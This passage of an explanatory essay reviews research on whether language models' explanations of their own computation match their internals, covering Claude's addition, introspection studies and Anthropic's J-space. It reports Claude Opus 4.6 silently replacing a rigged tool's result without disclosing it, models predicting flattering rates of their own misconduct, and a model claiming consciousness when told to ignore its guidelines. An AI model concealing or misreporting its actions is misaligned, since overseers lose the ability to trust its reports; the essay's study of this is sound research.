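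Sometimes a model carries out the steps correctly and fails only when it reports the result. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, call this a procedural hallucination. In their example, a model counts the r's in "strawberry" by listing the letters and keeping a running count. It counts the r's in the word correctly, but when its written working is long, it gives 6 or 8 as the final answer instead of 3. It seems to report a total from a longer stretch of its working instead of the count for one word.

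The main experiments use a simpler task. The prompt assigns a word to each of two labels, adds unrelated text and asks for the first label's word. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word after 256 tokens of unrelated text, a probe could still identify the right one 74% of the time, while guessing would be right 2% of the time. With 1,024 tokens of unrelated text, the model got none of 400 questions right. When the researchers repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, it got 399 right.

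In this task, the prompt contained the right word, so the model didn't have to compute it. The probe may have detected an unused trace of the prompt, as in Merin's experiments. Repeating the assignment also makes the task easier, so the improvement doesn't show that the model could have used the original assignment. The strawberry example is closer to a failure to report a computed result, since the correct count was already in the written working.

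Newer models can fail at counting in a different way. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), gemini-3.7-flash sometimes got the last digit of a count right but was off by a round hundred. The error remained when the model had to answer in a different format, so it didn't come from writing the final answer, but it could have come from a slip in the reasoning text. GPT-5.4 made no errors of 50 or 100, but the researchers tested it on at most 300 items.

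### What finding both failures would show

If a model sometimes explains a task correctly but does it wrongly, and sometimes the reverse, neither ability can depend entirely on the other. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It would fit Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion that Claude learned to explain addition separately from learning to add.

The evidence doesn't yet establish a clean double dissociation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong account of addition and Claude Sonnet 4's wrong decimal comparison come from different models and different tasks. Haiku's explanation was also presented as a report of what it had done, while Sonnet's told the user what to do. GPT-5-mini comes closer because both failures seem to occur in one game, but there are few cases and nobody traced how it chose its moves. A better study would use the same problems to ask one model for the answer,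 the general method and an account of how it reached the answer, then compare that account with the mechanism.

A model could learn to explain a procedure from some texts and to carry it out from others, yet still use many of the same parts for both, so even a clear result would not show that the two abilities use separate pathways. Researchers could test this by changing the features a model uses to compare decimals and checking whether its explanation of how to compare them also changes. They could also train a model only on explanations of a procedure and measure whether it gets better at carrying it out. If the abilities are largely separate, changing one should have little effect on the other.

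## Where self-descriptions come from in the training data

Claude 3.5 Haiku's training data contained many explanations of how people carry the 1, but none of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. Anthropic suggests that this may be why the model's explanation didn't match its method. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but it had to learn to do them internally without explanations to imitate.

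### One measure of error for two abilities

The first stage of training adjusts the network to predict the next token. For each token in a training text, the error to be reduced is

error = −log(probability the model gave to that token)

Pretraining does not check whether a model's explanation of addition matches how the model adds. When a training text contains "36 + 59 = 95", the error falls if the model gives 95 a higher probability, whatever internal steps produce it. When a text contains a teacher's explanation of column addition, the error falls if the model gives a higher probability to words such as "carry the 1". The error depends only on these probabilities, so training does not penalize a model that explains carrying but adds without it. Ordinary post-training does not check for a match either, because people or other models judge what a reply says without seeing how the network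 produced it.

If this account is right, models that add in different ways should give much the same explanation. They should mention carrying when a person would need to carry, even if their own pathways treat all sums alike. The accurate parts of an explanation should be those where the model's method happens to match the human one, such as combining the 6 and the 9. Claude's one reply fits these predictions, but a single reply is hardly a test of them.

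The account could also be wrong. Training doesn't require a connection between adding and explaining, but one could still form. For example, Claude had to add 6 and 9 again to write "6+9=15", and it may have used the same lookup feature that helped produce the 95. A network that reuses parts in this way might learn to describe some of what those parts do.

Training can create a more direct connection when the explanation comes before the answer. Rewarding a model for correct answers also favours written steps that help it reach them. Dalton compared Olmo-3-7B's accuracy with and without written reasoning, on problems where it completed both kinds of reply. Only the version that had gone through reinforcement learning did significantly better with reasoning, by 6.2 percentage points. This is modest evidence, since its gain was not significantly larger than the early version's. This kind of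 reinforcement learning wouldn't make explanations written after the answer more accurate, because they come too late to affect it.

### Where "As an AI language model" comes from

Claude's training data isn't public, so outside researchers can't trace what it says about carrying to particular texts. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced another kind of self-description to training texts, using two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers released versions saved at many points during training.

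Šekrst tested 66 of these checkpoints from the first stage of training, 34 from Pythia and 32 from OLMo 2. Šekrst also tested OLMo 2 at three post-training stages: after imitating example dialogues, after learning from preferred and rejected replies, and as finally released. Šekrst collected about 90,000 continuations and counted phrases in four collections of text: the Pile, which is Pythia's training data; Dolma, a close substitute for OLMo 2's training data; and the two much smaller sets used in OLMo 2's post-training.

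| Occurrences per billion tokens | Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. It does occur in Dolma, which includes text from after chatbots became common, but OLMo 2 did not pick up the usual denials from there, although Šekrst had expected it to. After four trillion tokens, the model still gave "feelings" a probability of 0.0013 as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". It gave "access" 0.96, in line with how often people write that they don't have access to something. Training on 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues then raised the probability of "feelings"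 to 0.25.

Preference training changed how the model used what it had learned. The share of affirmative replies to Šekrst's direct questions about matters such as consciousness and feelings fell from 25% before this training to 12% after it.

The model had learned something about chatbots before post-training. Of the first-person statements about being an AI that it made at that stage, 74% came when the prompt asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. Post-training made this character the default speaker, but the effect depended on the hidden markers that show whose turn it is. When Šekrst removed them, the share of the released model's replies in which it called itself an AI fell from 34% to 5%.

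### Reference and causation

Šekrst proposes two conditions that a self-report must meet to count as evidence for what it reports:

- **Reference:** the "I" in the report picks out the system that produces it.
- **Causation:** the state that the report describes helps to produce the report.

A model's description of its own state can be true even if the state did not cause it. Similarly, a recording of someone saying that it is raining may be true when it plays, but it carries no information about today's weather. To test a model's report, researchers can ask whether it would have changed if the state had been different and the prompt the same.

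Šekrst concludes that the models fail the reference condition before post-training. Pythia described itself as an AI in only 62 of 42,500 continuations, and a manual check found that all 62 were accidental. The released version of OLMo 2 speaks as an AI, but what it says depends heavily on the wording of the question. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question but claimed to be in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. Šekrst found no evidence that either answer depended on an internal state, so the denials are no better evidence than the claims.

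Finding the source of a phrase doesn't rule out that an internal state also helped produce it. People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, as Šekrst acknowledges, and their reports can still depend on what they feel. The models in the study are also very small, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the questions are about consciousness, with none about arithmetic.

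The causation condition is easier to test for arithmetic than for consciousness. Researchers have identified features that Claude uses to add, so they could change those features, keep the prompt the same and check whether Claude's explanation changes. Nobody knows how to identify consciousness in a network independently of what the model says about it. The wording of Claude's arithmetic explanations probably has a different origin too. Explanations of carrying were common long before chatbots existed, so Claude could have learned them in the first stage of training.

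### Descriptions that fit any assistant

If models learn to describe themselves from text about AI, a model's description should fit other models about as well as it fits that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this for descriptions of behaviour, using nine evaluations that covered demographic bias, giving in to pushback, general capability, cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and several kinds of misconduct by AI agents. They ran twelve models from six developers, counting three frontier models twice, with and without reasoning.

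Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under different conditions. The pushback test, for example, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, across different academic subjects. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rise and fall exactly with the behaviour, and 0 would mean no relationship. They also asked the models the same questions about capable AI agents in general.

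| What the model was given | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself gave no advantage over asking other models about themselves. With the exact test questions, a model's behaviour correlated more strongly with the average of other models' predictions about themselves (0.35) than with its own predictions. Averaging reduces noise, which could explain some of the difference. A fairer comparison uses a single model's predictions, which had a correlation of 0.27 with that model's behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

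The models had individual tendencies that they could have reported. On the capability test, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, so each model had little that was distinctive to report. On tests of whether agents follow company policies, that share reached about 97%.

First-person framing did clearly make the models' predictions more flattering. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact questions, the difference was 0.09. On the capability test, where a high rate is good, the framing raised their predictions. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than their planned comparisons.

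The frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were not detectably better than the smaller models at describing themselves. Across the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their correlation was 0.02 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement is still possible. Where the frontier models did predict better, the improvement wasn't specific to predictions of their own behaviour.

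Blandfort and Pawar's explanation resembles Anthropic's. They suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text, and that neither the first stage of training nor preference training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies.

However, their study tests behaviour rather than computation, and a model may be able to report one more easily than the other. Blandfort and Pawar point out that no single forward pass represents a tendency that shows up across many situations, whereas a property of one reply can be present in the pass that produces it. Claude added 36 and 59 in a single pass, so in principle a model might be able to report the steps it used more easily than its tendency to give in to pushback.

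Comșa and Shanahan described a case in which a model correctly inferred its own sampling temperature, and they considered this a minimal form of introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) repeated the test with more prompts and settings and found that models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. Models can roughly recognize text produced at a high temperature, so they can sometimes give the right answer by reading the text.

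### Models that have read about their own circuits

Articles such as ByteByteGo's newsletter piece *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks* now retell the addition study that Anthropic published in March 2025. A later model trained on such articles might explain that it estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately. That explanation could be correct, but the model might have learned it from text, as Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to write about carrying.

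A recited explanation could also be wrong, because the published mechanism is Claude 3.5 Haiku's and a later model may add numbers differently. Retellings can also overstate how certain a finding is. Anthropic wrote that the mismatch "may reflect" two kinds of learning, but ByteByteGo states as fact that the processes are completely separate. ByteByteGo also says that the part of Claude that generates explanations can't access Claude's strategies, though no trace has shown this.

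There is a precedent for published research affecting later results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites Aiyappa and colleagues, who observed that ChatGPT's benchmark scores improved after researchers published papers evaluating it. That observation did not concern self-descriptions. No known study has checked how often later Claude models describe the two pathways when asked how they add, or whether they learned the description from published accounts.

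Reading about introspection can also help a model report something it does have access to. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested whether it could detect them. Giving the model information about how AI introspection might work raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points, according to the abstract. The model wasn't just repeating what it had read, because general information about introspection couldn't reveal when the researchers had inserted a concept. A model that has read about the two addition pathways might likewise be better at recognising them in itself.

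### How to separate recitation from access

A good test of where self-descriptions come from would include models whose training text contradicts their actual mechanism. Researchers could train copies of a model to add by two different methods, A and B, and then train each copy on documents that describe it as using one or the other. The most informative copies would be those that use method A but were trained on documents describing method B. If such a copy describes its method as B, the description probably comes from the documents, whereas a description of A would suggest that the copy probably has some access to its own computation.

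Researchers already have a way to plant the false account. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes training models on 40,000 artificial documents of about 500 tokens each, written to support a false claim about a subject such as Roman concrete. Creating two reliable methods of addition would be harder. Researchers would also have to trace each copy again after training it on the documents, in case this had changed how it adds.

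In a simpler version, researchers would alter the features a model uses while it adds, then ask it how it got the answer. The answer should stay the same, because if it changed from 95 to 98, the model could work out a new explanation from the 98 without any access to the change in its features.

A model can also infer the method from the question. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection must not be solvable from cues in the input. They re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. In several of these, simple classifiers that used only the input did at least as well as the models. The numbers in an addition problem are also a cue, because anyone who knows column addition can see that 36 + 59 involves a carry. The two methods in the test should therefore be ones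 that a model couldn't guess from the sum.

No known study has run such a test on addition. In the closest experiment, described in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as choosing a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had five randomly generated preferences, for example about noise and price. The models saw only pairs of options and the correct choices, so they couldn't have read the preferences anywhere.

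In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the strength of each preference as a number, then compared these numbers with the preferences implied by its choices. At an early checkpoint, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated well with the intended preferences (0.82), but its reports correlated poorly with its choices (0.25). At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nothing in the training had rewarded accurate reports.

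Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the network by removing the trained changes layer by layer. The results suggested that the later checkpoint stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. The researchers suggest that the parts of the network that already turn information into words could then use the preferences. In support of this idea, a 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences poorly when they trained all 40 of its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

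In a further test on 32 pairs of models, the researchers compared the parts of the added training that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The similarity was 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. This suggests that the accurate reports drew partly on the same information as the choices.

These results are evidence against the strongest version of Anthropic's explanation, that ordinary training leaves doing and explaining unconnected. A connection can form without anyone training for it, but it doesn't form reliably. In the comparison across sizes of Qwen3, every model learned to make the choices, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. After training, reports from the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to contradict their choices.

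A set of preferences is also simpler to report than a procedure. The model had to state five numbers it had learned over thousands of examples, not the steps it had just used to reach one answer. Singh and colleagues note that accurate reports in a similar earlier study may come from stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring a computation as it happens.

Atkinson and colleagues also didn't give the model a false description of the characters' preferences, so it is unclear whether the model would have followed that description or the actual preferences. With addition, such a conflict is present from the start, because ordinary training text describes the schoolbook method many times.

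## Cases in which a model's report matches its internal state

The largest Qwen3 model that learned to choose for fictional characters could also describe the preferences behind its choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers correctly but gave a mostly wrong account of how it did so. Models therefore seem able to report some parts of their computation and not others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic argue that what Claude can report comes from a small part of its activations, and that most of its computation takes place outside that part. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

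### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

If a model can report something, the activations that represent it should be able to make the model write the corresponding word, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the activations near the end of the network, at the same token and at all later ones. They did this for 1,000 passages of ordinary text and averaged the results:

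J = average of (change in final activations / change in activations at this layer)

J is a table of the average effect of each number in this layer's activations on each number in the final ones. Mathematicians call such a table a Jacobian. To read the activations on a new prompt, the researchers multiply them by J and apply the network's last stage, which gives every token a score:

token scores = last stage of the network (J × activations)

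The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives the highest scores to the tokens that these activations tend to make the model write, on average across many contexts.

J is averaged across prompts because a pattern can promote a word on one prompt only because of what that prompt asks. A pattern for France makes "Paris" likely after a question about capitals, but not in most other texts. The logit lens leaves out J, which amounts to assuming that activations in the middle of the network have the same format as those at the end. The J-lens corrects for the difference, so its results are readable at earlier layers, though not in the first third of the network.

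For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. The word appears neither in the prompt nor in Claude's answer, which is 8. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations, Claude answered 6.

The J-lens links each token to a direction in the activations, called the token's J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding together a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. It isn't a separate region of the network. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, a large enough mixture of J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation, so only the limit on their number distinguishes the J-space. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in Claude's activations.

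### Reading a report and changing it

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude answered "Soccer". They repeated this for 14 categories, including countries and animals. The order of the candidate words in the lens usually correlated strongly with their order in Claude's output.

Reading the activations is weak evidence here because the lens may only be detecting the next word, so the researchers also changed the activations. When they replaced the "Soccer" component with an equally large "Rugby" component, Claude named rugby as the sport it had thought of. In a larger test, they swapped in words that were not among Claude's ten most likely answers, and 88% of these words rose into the top five.

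That result is close to true by definition, since the J-lens vector for "Rugby" is a direction that makes the model write "Rugby". The researchers ran a fairer test with directions found another way. They recorded Claude's activations after prompts that said "Tell me about" and then named a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the difference into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, scaled both to the same size and repeated the swap.

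| What the researchers swapped | Share of the variation in the concept's representation | New word reached the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Part inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| Part outside the J-space | about 93% | 5% |

The 5% fell to zero when the researchers also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. Claude's answer therefore depended almost entirely on a small part of its representation of the concept.

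In a concept injection experiment, researchers added a J-lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" while Claude read a question about implanted thoughts. They also wrote the start of Claude's reply, which claimed that it had noticed such a thought. Claude then named the right concept in most trials.

Another experiment shows that a model's report can conflict with its other behavior. Researchers gave Claude eight passages whose language was obvious but not stated. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read the question. When asked, Claude said the language was French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. Claude must have also represented the language somewhere else,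 in a representation that its report didn't use.

Some information enters the J-space only when a question requires it. Claude tracks the length of a line to break the text in the right place. While it did this, the J-lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude answered 46. With the same swap, it answered 65. Claude answered correctly for nearly all of the 11 passages, so it can accurately report a quantity that it normally uses without the J-space. The experiment doesn't show whether Claude retrieved the existing count or counted again.

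Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that Claude will tell you what is in the J-space if you ask what it is thinking about. This is too strong, because a model can leave out something it could report. Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a rigged code tool's wrong result without mentioning it, and in a similar case the J-lens showed "secret" just after the wrong result appeared. In another test, the researchers started Claude's reply with the option it had previously rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet Claude went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases.

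### What Claude can do without the J-space

If the J-space is needed for deliberate reasoning but not for routine processing, removing it should damage only some abilities. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Claude on 14 tasks. At every token, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a range of layers, except those for words Claude was already likely to write next, to avoid simply deleting its answer.

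Even the most extensive removal had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative or whether a sentence was grammatical, or finding an answer in a given passage. Accuracy on two-step questions, such as the one about the spider's legs, fell to near zero. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and open trivia questions dropped well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact.

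Claude's performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps contain information that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. If so, written reasoning can partly substitute for the J-space, because the model can read results from its own text instead of keeping them internally.

The researchers describe the tasks Claude could still do without the J-space as automatic, but they have no independent way to tell in advance which tasks are. They suggest defining automatic processing in a language model as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, which would make the finding true by definition. The results could also reflect the type of answer each task required. In most of the tasks Claude could still do, it chose from given options or copied from a given text, while in most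 of those it did worse on, it had to find its own words. Removing directions that promote words might make finding them harder, whether or not the task requires deliberate reasoning. The experiment with the Spanish passages is better evidence for the distinction between automatic and deliberate processing, because the researchers changed a single concept and Claude continued to write freely.

Removing part of the J-space also changed how Claude described its own experience. Its replies remained fluent but became flatter and more mechanical. The same happened when it described an imagined person's experience of waiting for bad news, so the effect isn't specific to reports about itself. The removal may have weakened a general ability to write about experience, which would fit the evidence that many self-descriptions are generic.

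### How much the method guarantees

A tool designed to find representations that a model can put into words will find ones that the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected some relationship of this kind because of how the tool was built. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, likewise describe reportability as "the very thing the J-space was built to capture". Both are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the study. The theory holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available for speech, reasoning and control of action, and processes the rest unconsciously. They regard the match between this theory and the J-space as a landmark result.

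Anthropic also invited comments from four researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long extend the objection to another finding. J-lens vectors influence unusually many of the network's later parts, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as a sign that the J-space broadcasts information. But the lens selects vectors that can have large effects, so this selection could explain their wide influence, even if each vector works in its own way.

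Butlin and colleagues consider the main finding nontrivial because nobody could have predicted all the effects of these vectors. The definition of the J-lens doesn't guarantee that Claude will reason with the same representations it reports. To test whether it does, the researchers used 90 two-step questions and built a direction for each unstated middle step without using the J-lens. Swapping the J-space part of that direction changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the rest of the direction. The 28% fell to 6% when they kept the concept out of the J-space. Swaps of the middle step also worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, so the middle step's vector wasn't just another representation of the answer.

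Butlin and colleagues also ask whether the reportable representations form a single system or a collection of items that become reportable in different ways. The answer affects how far the results generalise for self-descriptions. If there is a single system, evidence about animals and countries would also bear on the steps of a calculation, but if each kind of content becomes reportable in its own way, researchers would have to test calculations separately.

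Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of Anthropic's results on an open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article explaining the method, sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model.

### Results of a calculation and the steps between them

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49 without writing any steps. In the J-lens, 21 reached the top rank first, then 42, then 49. The researchers did not ask Claude how it had reached the answer.

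They then changed these values in Sonnet 4.5. Replacing 42 with 63 made the answer 70 much more likely, as expected if the model goes on to add 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made a different answer more likely:

63 × 2 + 7 = 133

The same number led to different answers depending on which intermediate result it replaced, so the later steps use these results. The J-space also contained the word "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" made Claude answer 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

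The result of the first addition, 21, was in the J-space, but swapping the 4 or the 17 there had essentially no effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this addition takes place outside the J-space. The final addition was partly visible in the J-space, since swapping the 7 made the expected answer more likely but didn't make it the top choice.

This may explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. It may be unable to report the pathways that estimate the sum and find its last digit. Dehaene and Naccache note that people also invent explanations of their own mental processes. They cite the addition study as a sign that the J-space has the same limitation, but acknowledge that this "isn't yet sufficiently documented".

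The idea is still a hypothesis, because nobody has compared the J-space with a model's explanation of a sum, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is older than the models in the J-space study. The experiment on line length also counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. Claude could report a count that it normally used outside the J-space, so it might also be able to report an estimate if asked.

The J-lens may also miss numerical information that a model can report. Swapping one number word for another, in questions about related numbers, never produced the expected answer in 48 attempts at normal strength, while swapping countries succeeded in 42 of 48. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in a form that doesn't line up with single tokens. Properties such as "a sum near 92" and "ends in 5" also have no single-token names. When the researchers applied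 the J-lens to a feature for sums ending in 95, it showed that the feature responds to numbers ending in 5 and to numbers near 95. The lens can therefore describe such a feature, but only as a pattern across many number tokens.

The arithmetic results also show the difference between reporting what a model represents ("I was thinking of soccer") and reporting how it computed something ("I carried the 1"). A model can report what it represents by turning one representation into a word. To report how it computed something, it also has to get right which representations led to which others. The J-lens gives little help with identifying those links because, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, it might list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are connected.

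A model could still give a fairly accurate account of a long calculation by listing its intermediate results in order. For the prompt above, it could report that it got 21, doubled it to get 42 and then reached 49. But if someone asked how it had added 4 and 17, it might have no intermediate result to report and would then probably describe the schoolbook method. The same is true of 36 + 59, which Claude computes in one pass, because the only result with an obvious name is the answer.

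### Models trained to report on themselves

Training can increase the range of things a model reports accurately. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet surroundings. The models saw only the choices, but they could then state the weights fairly accurately. Further training on accurate reports made the models' reports more accurate, including those about decisions the researchers had not trained them to make.

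A decision weight describes part of a process, since it is how strongly a factor affects a choice. But reports of these weights, like the Qwen3 models' reports of their preferences, could come from stored self-knowledge.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe what their features represent, how changes to their activations affect the output, and which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. The correct descriptions used in training came from interpretability experiments. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could also answer questions about new cases. A model generally explained its own computations better than a different model trained for the same task, even when the other model was more capable.

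That comparison is the strongest reason to think the explanations use something specific to the model. If they relied only on general knowledge about language models, the more capable model should have done at least as well. But the advantage could come from a model already using its own format for representing information, which could make its features easier for it to interpret, rather than from observing a computation as it happens. Natural language autoencoders similarly use copies of the model whose activations they describe.

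The accuracy of the reports also depends on the methods that supplied the training answers. If an attribution graph misses a carry, a model trained on descriptions of that graph would learn to leave it out too. The model could still be useful for answering questions about thousands of prompts that researchers don't have time to trace, and researchers could check a sample of its answers by intervention.

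## When an account of a computation counts as wrong

One calculation can have several correct descriptions, and a sentence that is false as one kind of description may be true as another. Calling Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 wrong therefore assumes that it describes the same thing as the circuit trace.

### Three levels of description

The vision scientist David Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, distinguished three levels of explanation for a machine that processes information. The most abstract level is what the machine computes and why. The second is the algorithm it uses and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The third is the machine's physical form.

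Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. At the most abstract level, it adds prices, and addition is the right operation because, among other things, the order of the goods shouldn't affect the bill. It usually adds the last digits first and carries when they come to more than 9. Physically, it may consist of cogs or transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure, though the physical process is very different.

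"I carried the 1" is a claim about procedure. A correct sum is compatible with the claim but doesn't confirm it, since methods other than column addition also give the right sum. The fact that Claude contains only lists of numbers doesn't refute it, because the claim isn't about physical form. A cash register, for example, carries without containing a handwritten 1. Claude's claim that it added the ones and "then" the tens is also about procedure, because Marr places the difference between serial and parallel processing at that level.

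Marr adds that the choice of procedure depends on how the machine represents numbers. For example, addition is easier with Arabic numerals than with Roman numerals. Carrying requires numbers split into columns, so that one column can pass a digit to the next. The trace of Claude showed features for last digits and for approximate sizes. A size such as "near 36" is not a column, so there is no obvious place for a carry to go.

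### Justifying an answer and reporting its cause

One defence of Claude's reply is that "how did you get that?" may be a request for a justification. A teacher who asks a pupil this may want to be shown that the answer is right, and column addition does that because anyone can check the steps. A programmer looking for a fault asks the same question to learn which steps actually produced the output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a good explanation suits the goals and background knowledge of the person receiving it. Someone checking a bill would find column addition more useful than a list of Claude's features.

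The wording of the reply counts against this defence, though not decisively. Claude wrote that it "carried the 1", which sounds like a report of something it did, but people sometimes justify a result this way too, for example when they first guessed it. A better test would be to ask Claude whether it used these steps to reach 95 or was showing why 95 is correct. If Claude chose the second option, its first reply would be a sound justification that makes no claim about its computation. If it insisted that it had used the steps, the defence would fail.

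Even if the defence succeeds, the reply is weak evidence about Claude. A model that had memorised all 10,000 sums could give the same justification, so a user couldn't use it to predict which sums a model would get wrong.

### How people report mental arithmetic

People also describe their mental arithmetic loosely, and psychologists often rely on those descriptions, so it may seem unfair to hold Claude to a stricter standard. In *Give or Take*, participants reported solving about 63% of additions by remembering the answer, 24% by counting and 10% by transforming the problem. In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, two judges sorted children's accounts into five categories and agreed on 97% of the problems, which shows that the accounts were clear but not that they were accurate.

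When researchers have better evidence than a person's own account, they treat an account that conflicts with it as wrong rather than loosely worded. *The influence of home environmental factors on kindergarten children's addition strategy use* describes how experimenters watched children add and then asked them how they had done it. If a child counted on their fingers but claimed to have just known the answer, the experimenters recorded finger counting. They used the child's explanation only when they had not seen a strategy themselves. A circuit trace is less direct evidence than watching a child's fingers, but researchers can use it in the same way to check a model's description of its computation.

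The categories for subtraction also show how loosely people normally describe their methods. One category is for children who subtracted the units first and then the tens, and another is for children who worked from left to right, breaking the problem into smaller ones. A child could describe either method in almost any words, but a child who used one and reported the other would be put in the wrong category. Claude's description differs from its computation by at least that much. If we judge Claude as we judge people, we can therefore accept imprecise wording, but not a description of a different method.

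### Whether the carry exists at a coarser level

Claude's reply could still be true at a coarser level than the trace. "I drove north and then east" can be true even though it leaves out every bend in the road. Causal abstraction is a way to test such descriptions. Geiger and colleagues treat a high-level description as a small causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. For 36 + 59, column addition gives:

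ones total = 6 + 9 = 15

last digit = 5

carry = 1, because the ones total is at least 10

tens = 3 + 5 + carry = 9

Researchers also need a translation from the network's activations to the values of these variables. The description is true of the network if intervening on the activations has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the causal model:

translation of (network after the intervention) = causal model after the corresponding change

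In this model of column addition, setting the carry to 0 changes the answer to 85, and setting the ones total to 8 changes it to 88. If Claude uses column addition, researchers should be able to produce the same answers by changing some part of its activations in the corresponding way. *MIB* applied this kind of test to two open language models and found at best weak signs of a carry.

The experiments on Claude provide evidence about one link in the model, from the ones total to the tens digit. Reversing Claude's last-digit features left the estimate that determines the tens digit mostly unchanged, so that link seems to be missing.

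"I carried the 1" is consistent with this result if it means only that the sizes of the 6 and the 9 affected the tens digit. They did, because with 52 instead of 59 the answer would have been 88. But this is true of every correct method of addition, including a memorised table. Read this way, the statement describes no procedure, only Claude's ability to add.

Another way to save the claim is to choose a more elaborate translation. The carry can be worked out from the finished answer and the tens digits of the two numbers:

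9 − (3 + 5) = 1

Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar trick. Their task is to decide whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The natural procedure is to compare the first pair, compare the second pair and then compare the two results. They describe another circuit that computes the answer directly from all four objects and also compares the first pair. It never compares the second pair separately, but the result of that comparison can be recovered from the other two results, and a complicated enough intervention can control it as if the circuit had computed it. By their definition, this circuit does implement the natural procedure. They accept that conclusion, but say that not every true claim that a circuit implements a procedure explains much.

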